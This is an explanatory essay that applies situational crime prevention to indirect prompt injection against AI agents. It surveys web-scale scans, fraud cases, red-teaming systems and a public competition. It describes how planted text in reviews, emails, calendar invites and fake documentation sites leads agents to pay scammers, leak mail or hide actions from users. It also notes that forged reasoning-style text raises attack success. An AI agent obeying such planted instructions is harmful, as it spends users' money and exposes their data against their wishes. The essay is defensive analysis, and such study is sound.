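# Reducing attackers' opportunities when AI agents read hostile web content

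## Hostile web content and the idea of reducing opportunity

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by reading outside material and using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that someone places in that material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through a web page, an email or a file, so that the attacker never deals with the agent directly. In late 2026 researchers still widely regarded indirect injection as the top security threat to agents, according to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), and no defence yet stops every attempt.

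Situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology, began with a similar assumption, that some people will always be willing to steal or defraud. Its founders looked for changes to shops, cars, telephones and buildings that would make a particular offence harder, riskier or less profitable. Whether their approach also works against people who plant instructions for agents depends on what such an attack requires, starting with how an agent reads a page.

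### How planted text reaches an agent

Suppose a woman uses a shopping agent. She has saved a payment card with it and left it signed in to her mailbox so that it can find order confirmations and answer sellers. She asks it to buy a kettle for under £40 and goes off to do something else. The agent works in a loop. The model produces a search request, the browser tool runs the search, and software adds the results to the text the model has already received. The model then uses all of this text to produce its next action. After a few rounds, the accumulated text, known as the context window, holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own notes, several product descriptions and a few dozen customer reviews, including one that a stranger wrote for agents rather than shoppers to read.

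Developers try to keep these parts distinct with role tags, which mark each stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. A web page arrives under the tool tag, which is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but must never obey it. The model still receives everything as one continuous stream of tokens, or word fragments, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much the tags achieve. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded each passage. Because the wording was identical, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening and found that the tags made almost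 no difference to the scores of passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning. These passages scored 85 per cent as reasoning under the correct tag, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text.

That result comes from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues checked the pattern on others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with role confusion, from 2 per cent where the classifiers measured the least to 70 per cent where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but the researchers also intervened directly. They reworded forged passages that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The shopping agent can therefore give a review the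 user's authority if the review sounds like a request from the user.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database never interprets the input as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a language model has no separate category for instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to the grammar of database languages, which lets a parser separate code from data, whereas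 ordinary language offers no such boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same mathematical space with no enforced separation. The theorem does not rule out perfect prevention through a different architecture, or through controls that sit outside the model and do not depend on its judgement.

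An agent could not avoid the problem by ignoring every instruction on a page, because shopping consists largely of following instructions, such as to choose a size, enter a voucher code or reply to confirm a delivery slot. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that whether a piece of text is an attack depends on the text, the task the user authorised and the surrounding system. A request for a home address is routine when it comes from the courier after a purchase, but the same words from a stranger before any purchase are probably the start of a fraud.

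When an agent obeys planted text, the consequences depend on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, lists forwarding private email, sending money, and editing or deleting files among the possibilities. It also describes an attack found by a second model, which OpenAI had trained to search for them. The attacking model put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Similarly, the agent of the woman who wanted a kettle could order something else to another address, or copy her correspondence to a stranger. Access to her mailbox may well be the greater worry, since many of her other accounts will send their password resets there.

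OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses such cases using two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a channel for influencing the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes harmful under that influence. The shopping agent's sources are product listings, reviews and incoming mail. Its sinks are the card, outgoing mail and the ability to open links, since a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. The mailbox is therefore both a source and a sink. An agent with sources and no sinks can still mislead its user about products, but it cannot spend her money. This approach shifts attention from whether an attacker can trick the model to what the attacker would gain by doing so, and criminologists had made a similar shift some decades earlier.

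### Crime as a matter of opportunity

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at the British Home Office studied whether hostels and training schools reformed young offenders. They found that a youth's chance of absconding or reoffending during his stay depended more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. This suggested that managers could remove some of the opportunities for misconduct, and that perhaps the same could be done for everyday crime. Ronald Clarke, who worked in the Home Office research unit, became the person most associated with the programme that followed, known as situational crime prevention. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as a set of opportunity-reducing measures that target highly specific forms of crime, alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier,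 less rewarding or less excusable. The programme tries to make acting on criminal inclinations less attractive, rather than to remove the inclinations themselves.

Clarke insists that preventive measures be designed for specific crimes. He cites a study of one British city in which burglars after cash and jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Measures against one group would have done little about the other. "Prompt injection" also covers several crimes. Diverting the kettle money and reading the woman's mail use different sinks, so a measure that hinders one may not affect the other.

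Clarke reports some large effects. Baggage and passenger screening contributed to a fall in airline hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. Screens on post office counters in London cut robberies by an estimated 40 per cent. Caller ID reduced obscene and annoying calls in New Jersey by about a quarter, although many people would have thought such calls too compulsive to deter. Clarke's book deliberately collects successes, so these figures indicate what the approach can achieve but are weak evidence of how often it works.

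Two theories underlie the programme. The first, the rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish in the mid-1980s, holds that offenders commit crimes to get ordinary things such as money, status or excitement, and that they choose how to get them, though often hastily and with poor information. Clarke and Cornish separated the long process by which a person becomes involved in some kind of crime from the much shorter decision to commit a particular one. Situational prevention addresses only the decision. Applied to AI agents, it deals with why an attacker thought planting text in a kettle review was worth the trouble, rather than why they took up fraud.

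Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. They held that a predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Their best-known example was the growth of residential burglary in the United States during the 1960s. Most of the rise could be explained without people becoming more inclined to commit crime. More homes stood empty in the daytime because more people lived alone and more women had jobs, and televisions had become light enough to carry.

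The shopping agent resembles one of those empty houses. The attacker is the offender, and the woman's money and mail are the target. The woman herself would be the obvious guardian, since she would notice an odd order if she were placing it, but she gave the job to an agent so that she could be elsewhere. Other guardians remain, including the marketplace that moderates reviews and the bank that checks payments. The requirement of a shared place and time fits less well, because a planted review can sit on a page for months until an agent comes by. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) nevertheless applied the framework to online crime in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*. They warned that displacement, the shifting of crime elsewhere, is a particular concern online because offenders can move their operations very easily.

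When web content is hostile, the offender manipulates the agent. Two criminological studies from late 2026, *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), instead treat the agent as the offender and examine rule-breaking that no attacker instigated.

Practitioners use a list of 25 techniques, five under each of five headings, which Cornish and Clarke put into its present form in 2003. The physical examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the right-hand column applies the same headings to the shopping agent.

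| Heading | Physical example | Shopping-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Training the model to resist known kinds of planted instruction |
| Increase the risks | Red light cameras | Logging payments and messages, with an alert when an attempted action fails |
| Reduce the rewards | Pre-paid cards for pay phones | A payment card with a low spending limit |
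| Reduce provocations | Rapid repair of vandalism, to discourage imitation | Quick removal of planted text before other people copy it |
| Remove excuses | Rental agreements | Marketplace rules against listings that address instructions to agents |

The headings do not all suit the same offenders. Cornish and Clarke (2003) wrote *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* in reply to the criminologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that situations can create the motive for a crime as well as the chance to commit it. They accepted part of his argument and expanded the list. But they maintained that only techniques that increase perceived effort or risk, or reduce the expected reward, have much chance of working on predatory offenders, who are already willing to offend and have no scruples. Rules and appeals to conscience work mainly on basically law-abiding people who commit minor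 offences and like to have an excuse.

Someone who plants text to empty a stranger's bank account plainly belongs with the predators, which is the reason to concentrate on effort, risk and reward. But attackers are probably a mixed group. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. That person may have a conscience and a reputation to protect, and an explicit rule on the application form might be enough to stop them. An analysis limited to effort, risk and reward will miss some simple remedies for this kind of attacker.

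The risks an offender perceives can differ from the actual risks. Clarke's 1983 definition, which Evidence-Based Policing reproduces, refers to risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". Cornish and Clarke explain the distinction with the example of a window, which is either open or shut, though whether a burglar notices and what he makes of it depend on his skill and experience. A steering lock obstructs a thief and, because he can see it through the windscreen, also discourages him from trying.

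Attackers often cannot see the protections around an agent. The attacker who wrote the hostile kettle review cannot see the spending limit on the woman's card. The limit still caps what any one attack can take, which may be all that matters to her. It will discourage further attacks only after attackers learn, from their own failures or from publicity, that shopping agents yield little. A measure may therefore reduce losses for a long time without reducing attempts, although in the physical world the two usually fall together. A weak defence can also reduce attempts if attackers overestimate it and stay away.

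### Limits instead of immunity

Agent developers have reached a similar position. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and other social engineering, which deceives people into handing over money, access or information. The company doubted that prompt injection would ever be completely solved, and aimed to make it steadily harder to exploit. In March 2026, it made the comparison more precise.

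OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who is trusted to give refunds and gift cards for good reasons. Some of the people who write in will lie about a refund that never arrived, or make threats. The employer trains the worker and sets rules, but still expects some of the lies to succeed. So the company's systems limit how much any customer can receive in refunds and flag likely phishing emails, whatever the worker believes. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position and then building those. For the kettle, that could mean a payment service that refuses any order above £40, regardless of what the model has read. In ChatGPT, the approach includes Safe Url, which checks information about to be sent to a third party.

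The argument rests partly on how attacks have changed. Early attacks were blunt commands, which models have become better at disregarding. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, and it reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, but its action items include a statement that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve and submit employee details. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. A filter that inspects incoming text would have difficulty catching such an email, because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

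OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in presenting an unsolved flaw as a normal part of doing business. The National Cyber Security Centre does not sell agents, and its article reaches much the same conclusion. In it, David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a privileged component that an outsider without those privileges can trick into acting on the outsider's behalf. He thinks this flaw can be repaired in ordinary software but not in a language model, so he advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to rely on safeguards that follow fixed rules and contain no language model. He also passes on a principle from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista,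 that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A shopping agent reading strangers' reviews would then have no more access to the user's card than the strangers do. It would have to regain that access by a route that the reviews cannot influence, which is hard to arrange.

*OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, from the technology news site The Decoder, criticizes the comparison with scams. The article responds to the December post and predates the customer service analogy, but its objection applies to both. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, which people can learn to resist, while prompt injection exploits a technical defect in language models that only the developer can repair. On this view, equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least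 suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) lends the objection some support by comparing language models with a drive-through worker. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer, the worker will refuse, but language models comply with requests of that sort.

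The Decoder is right about the mechanism. The experiments of Ye and colleagues show that models assign authority to text by its style, a stranger failure than gullibility and one a sensible human would seldom commit. But the objection wrongly supposes that fixing this defect would end the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does even if the agent follows no outside instruction, for example through the values it passes to its tools. A false account number on an invoice could do this without containing any command.

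Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, develop the point furthest. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that separates instructions from data perfectly still has to decide whether the approval is real. They built 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, with one version in each pair claiming authority the user had not granted. Two widely used injection detectors, given only the emails, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. In a separate test, an automated procedure that kept revising the false context succeeded against an email assistant 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for fixed attacks.

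From this they argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking legitimate requests, because an attacker can falsely make any claim that would justify an action. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the agent cannot check such claims. An agent that could ask the head of department would be in a better position. The comparison with fraud holds to the extent that this check is a safeguard outside the model, like those a company sets up for its human staff, and would be needed even if the technical defect were fixed.

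The complaint about responsibility is stronger against OpenAI's December post, which advised users to review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, than against the customer service analogy. In the analogy, the employer sets the refund limit, and nobody blames the worker, let alone the customers, if the limit is missing. Taken seriously, the analogy gives the developer more work than a promise to improve the model would. It also allows for the conclusion that some jobs should not go to an agent at all. The Decoder doubts that agents should handle banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains, and David C concedes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

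## Who plants instructions for agents, and what they want

Developers of AI agents have known little about the people who plant instructions on web pages, because most of the early examples came from researchers demonstrating what an attacker could do. Choosing a defense requires knowing what those people want. A spending limit hinders someone who wants an agent to send money, but it does nothing about someone who wants it to write a poem about corn, and both kinds of request appear on real websites. During 2026, several groups looked for such text outside the laboratory.

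### Planted text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and got 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages.

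Only the Common Crawl data shows roughly how widespread planted text is, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for the phrases. In Common Crawl, 285 of the 24.8 million hosts carried it, or about one in 87,000. Probably few people are responsible, since 54 templates, or stock wordings, account for 95 per cent of all instances. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those affected, about once per host, which suggests a single operator or a shared server setting. One site holds 1,262 copies of an instruction to send users to a particular address.

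About 70 per cent of the instances sit where browsers never display them, such as in code comments, metadata, and the headers a server sends before the page. Site operators put 79.9 per cent on their own pages. Most of the rest came from other people's contributions, such as job adverts, and only 1.4 per cent came from forum comments and similar posts. The hostile kettle review, which a stranger leaves on somebody else's site, belongs to this rarest group. Common Crawl captures little that requires a login, so the true share of such posts could be higher.

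The researchers sorted the instances by objective. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one instruction can have several objectives.

| Objective | Instances | Share | What a typical instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the system | 8,894 | 58% | Random numbers, endless repetition or other useless output |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 27% | No reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
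| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 20% | A telltale word in the reply, or contact with a trap address |
| General override | 2,632 | 17% | A new task with no evident purpose |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Praise, citations or favourable reviews |
| Extracting data | 13 | 0.1% | The agent's standing instructions or other secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot identification as defensive. The offensive label is doubtful for disruption, the largest group. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, and a site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may well regard this as self-defence. No category or subcategory covers payments. Of the 1,521 reputation cases, 541 come from one website whose owner wants models to cite it as an authority, so the practice is less widespread than the total suggests.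 Job applicants promoting themselves account for 48.

To test whether the planted text works, the researchers picked 100 of the instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. When software had stripped the page down to plain text, the models followed the planted instruction 3.9 per cent of the time, and the small models did so 8 per cent of the time. When the format kept the page's structure, the overall rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, probably because the structure showed that the text was in a hidden element. But many of the structured pages were too long for some models, which failed on 20 per cent of trials with the page's code and 26 per cent with the full server response, so some of the apparent resistance came from failed trials. Snapshots of the page as a browser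 would render it give better evidence, because only 3.5 per cent of those trials failed, and compliance was 1.1 per cent. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then obeyed it.

These rates apply to crude, fixed text and a task without tools. They are consistent with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, where fixed attacks rarely worked but repeatedly revised ones nearly always did. The instructions people have so far planted on the web are evidently much weaker than those a determined attacker could produce.

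The count of 15,387 is a lower bound, because a keyword search finds only the wordings on its list. It misses most text that is in another language, that the attacker has encoded or broken up, or that makes a plausible request without any telltale phrase. It would probably have missed the email about restructuring that OpenAI reproduced, with its false claim of authorisation. The search therefore undercounts skilled attackers more than clumsy ones. Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99 per cent of instances try to replace the model's task outright, but the search was built largely from phrases that do this, so such a result was likely.

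Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for well-known phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and efforts to keep agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. A few sites tried to steal data or have an agent delete its user's files, but these mostly looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working methods in 2025.

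Google's scan found that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be only a few more cases. The scan used the same archive as the other study and a similar search, so it would probably miss the same kinds of cases, and neither study can rule out that careful attackers went undetected.

### Attempts at fraud

Security companies, which search for malicious pages rather than sampling the web, have found something closer to ordinary crime. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Some advertising businesses use AI systems to review adverts, and the scam's makers had planted instructions telling those systems to approve the page. They made 24 attempts on the same page, hidden in different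 ways, and labelled some of the methods in the code.

Here the attacker tries to get an AI system that reviews adverts to approve one it should reject, and shoppers who see the advert stand to lose money. Unit 42 thought this was the first reported real-world case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed instance of the trick working against an ad-checking system in use. Bypassing moderation accounted for 9.5 per cent of the intents in the company's data. The most common intent, at 28.6 per cent, was again to make the AI produce useless output.

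Other pages target an agent's access to money. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, analyses ten live sites. One tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another steers them towards a donation link. Sewani takes the first site's exact sum and step-by-step directions as signs of a weapon meant for immediate use, but the page could as easily be a joke. Unit 42 lists the same site, and in its data the PayPal link carries the name of a sister website, which would be careless if the maker were a thief. Most people would also notice a $5,000 payment. Several of Sewani's other examples appear to be personal sites, including one that asks agents for the poem about corn.

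Sewani also infers from repeated wording on different sites that organised groups are sharing tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition in a far larger sample but no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known phrase from each other would produce the same repetition.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the clearest case of fraud. An attacker built a fake documentation site for a Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank higher in search results. An agent looking for help with a programming error would find hidden text saying that it needed a $3 licence key to fix the error, along with ways to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The price is low enough to pass for a routine expense. The site also offered the false key to human developers, so the attacker would still earn something if only people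 fell for it.

Zscaler traced ten code repositories, apparently all from the same attacker, that pointed to similar sites. The sites were supposedly about subjects such as restaurant bookings, visa applications and the release of new trainers. One of them is also on Unit 42's list, as a page that tries to make agents buy running shoes. The companies' totals therefore overlap, and adding them up would overcount the attackers.

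Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four paid for the licence: two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. A second malicious site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and presented itself to agents as the official address. Two models accepted this under some conditions, but none did when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site. As with the travel refund whose approval an agent could not verify, the outcome depended heavily on whether the model had something to check the claim against.

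### Attempts without confirmed losses

None of these reports documents a specific sum that a person or company lost because an agent obeyed planted text. The cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received money, but only in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler suggests the attacker had used it before. The four payments in the company's test used no real money.

Accounts of the case have nevertheless reported attempts as losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own report does not report any losses. Darktrace, another security company, says in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that there were at most a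 handful of documented victims of prompt injection as of May.

Some losses may go unrecognised. A $3 licence looks like any other purchase on a card statement, and a firm might never find out that its agent forwarded a document to a stranger. But large and frequent thefts would be hard to hide, because banks and customers would complain. Successful fraud against agents was therefore probably rare, at least up to mid-2026.

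### Why criminals have been slow to switch

Proofpoint, an email security company that watches closed criminal forums, reports in *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) that attackers have turned to AI systems less than many security leaders may have expected. It speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint acknowledges that this is a guess, but it fits the scarcity of losses. Google similarly reasons that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits, and that until recently even a compromised AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably.

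Trying to plant instructions for agents is getting cheaper. Proofpoint found sellers advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. A buyer charging $3 per false licence would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. The quality of the tools is uncertain. One PDF contained an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address, but in a part of the file that Proofpoint doubts an agent would process as intended. The advertisements also don't show that anyone has bought the tools, and Proofpoint had not seen hidden text in emails used regularly or on a large scale.

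The calendar invitations are more worrying, because some calendars add invitations automatically and an agent may summarise one before the user has opened anything. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated attacks through Google Calendar invitations in August 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. Less than a year later, sellers were advertising a tool that used the same channel. Google's observation that attackers had not yet used published research at scale may not hold for long.

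Attackers can target people and agents with the same email. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. In October 2026, Barracuda reported a phishing campaign that targeted both, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text intended to make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. A person would still have to open the attachment, so the agent's role was to make the email more credible. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found. But someone already sending phishing emails can add a few hidden lines with little effort, and loses nothing if the assistant ignores them.

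However, hidden text in an email is weak evidence of an attack on an agent. Microsoft (2026) observed a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a technique better known from prompt injection research, to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* covers more than a million phishing emails in which the senders hid innocuous text to make the messages look safer to filters. Both campaigns targeted people, and their scale suggests that most criminal effort was still aimed at people rather than agents.

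### Five kinds of attacker

The evidence points to at least five types of people who plant text for agents, though one person can belong to more than one.

Fraudsters want money, and they weigh effort and risk against profit. The maker of the false licence spread the risk over ten lures, kept the price low and sold to humans as well. Extra effort, a greater chance of being caught or a smaller payout should affect what such a person does, though they might respond by looking for easier targets.

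Reputation manipulators want customers, citations or a job, and they also weigh the likely gain against the risk. Unlike fraudsters, they can seldom hide who they are, because the instruction has to name the product or person it promotes. A spa that plants demands for glowing reviews, or an applicant who plants a claim that he is extremely qualified, therefore risks embarrassment and any penalties a search engine or employer chooses to apply.

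Pranksters and testers want a reaction, or want to know whether a machine is reading. Cornish and Clarke would count excitement and status as gains, so these people are not irrational. But planting a line of text takes almost no effort, and they aren't making money that a spending limit could reduce. Their fun depends on the model doing something silly, and they may lose interest if it stops doing so. Some testers have serious purposes. Search Engine Journal describes a litigant who hid text in a court filing and called it an audit of whether the court used AI. The court considered the attempt improper even though it failed.

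Site owners trying to keep bots away are probably the largest group in the web data, and "offenders" is often too strong a word for them. They weigh the trouble of adding a header against the harm scraping does them, and many would presumably prefer a reliable way to refuse access. They can currently state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, but AI agents do not consistently follow it. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the web needs machine-readable, enforceable access rules. For this group, resolving the complaint about scraping may achieve more than making the attack harder.

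Targeted spies want particular information from a particular organisation. There is very little public evidence of them. Only 13 instances in the largest study were attempts to extract data, and Google found little beyond experiments. But web scans are a poor way to find spies, who have good reason to send one well-researched email to one company instead of posting instructions where a crawler can collect them. Spies presumably weigh whether an attack is worthwhile as carefully as anyone, but they may value a single target so highly that a measure that makes the $3 licence scam unprofitable would hardly deter them.

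## Raising effort by making the model harder to fool

Much of the planted text on the web consists of copied stock phrases hidden in pages, so a model that ignored only the familiar phrases would defeat many attackers. Criminologists call this kind of measure target hardening, a term that also covers steering locks and post office screens. For an agent, this means training the model to resist planted instructions and filtering text before the model reads it.

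### How developers harden a model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. This requires many attacks, and people write them slowly. Developers have long employed red teams, testers who attack a system to find its flaws, and now train models to do the same work.

OpenAI built a model to attack its Atlas browser agent. The attacking model drafts a planted text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as though it had come across the text during a task. The simulator returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacking model uses to revise the text, often several times, before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacking model more likely to reuse strategies that worked. OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it and sends the new version to every user. The company's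 attacking model gets better feedback than a real attacker would, because outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger system in which an attacking model and a varied group of defending models train together. GPT-Red earns a reward when its text makes a defender misbehave. A defender earns one for both resisting the text and finishing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. An early version found that it could forge a model's private reasoning, which exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues studied. These forgeries worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that had trained against these systems.

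The main consequence for attackers is that known wordings stop working. Someone who could once paste in a phrase from a forum now has to experiment to find one that the training did not cover.

Filters add a separate obstacle. A typical filter is a classifier, a model that scores each piece of incoming text for how likely it is to contain planted instructions. If the score passes a threshold, the software removes the text, blocks the page or warns the user. The attacker now has to write something that fools the agent and that the classifier scores as harmless. If the two made unrelated mistakes, and the classifier missed one attack in ten and the agent followed one in ten, only one attack in a hundred would succeed. But a polite, plausible request may get past both, and the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested did little better than chance on emails of that sort.

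The threshold is also hard to set, because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on about one host in 87,000. If the same ratio held for pages, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 87 false alarms for every real attack. A shopping agent that stopped that often would annoy its user, so developers have a reason to let doubtful text through.

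### Measuring an attacker's effort

Safe makers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. The natural equivalent for agents would be how many hours an attacker needs to succeed once, but developers usually report either the attack success rate per attempt or the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The first success comes on average at the hundredth attempt, but half of all attackers would succeed by the sixty-ninth. A model that resists 99 per cent of attempts is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can try many times.

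Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on a model from the AI company Anthropic succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38 per cent of the time within ten tries and 99 per cent within 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6 and 63 per cent.

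One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts now succeed in only 43 per cent of scenarios. An attacker who has failed 99 times has probably picked a hard target, so the hundredth attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

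Results for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, also vary with the workflow. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would have reached 86 per cent by the tenth. Quoting a model's success rate without specifying the workflow can therefore mislead.

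Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. A person who studies each failure may do better on the fiftieth try than on the first, and someone who finds a text that works can reuse it. The number of attempts does not measure the labour behind them, because writing 1,000 variations by hand would take weeks, while a program could produce them overnight.

### The 2026 public competition

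*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement of this kind. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded only if the planted text made the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

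The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did not explain the differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more, which is a reason to hope that hardening works.

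The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, which suggests that finding attacks on the models of the time did not take a large budget. The figure is a poor estimate of what an attack costs, since many participants presumably also competed for interest or reputation.

Participants had more information than real attackers do. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone planting a hostile kettle review doesn't know what the woman asked for or which tools her agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

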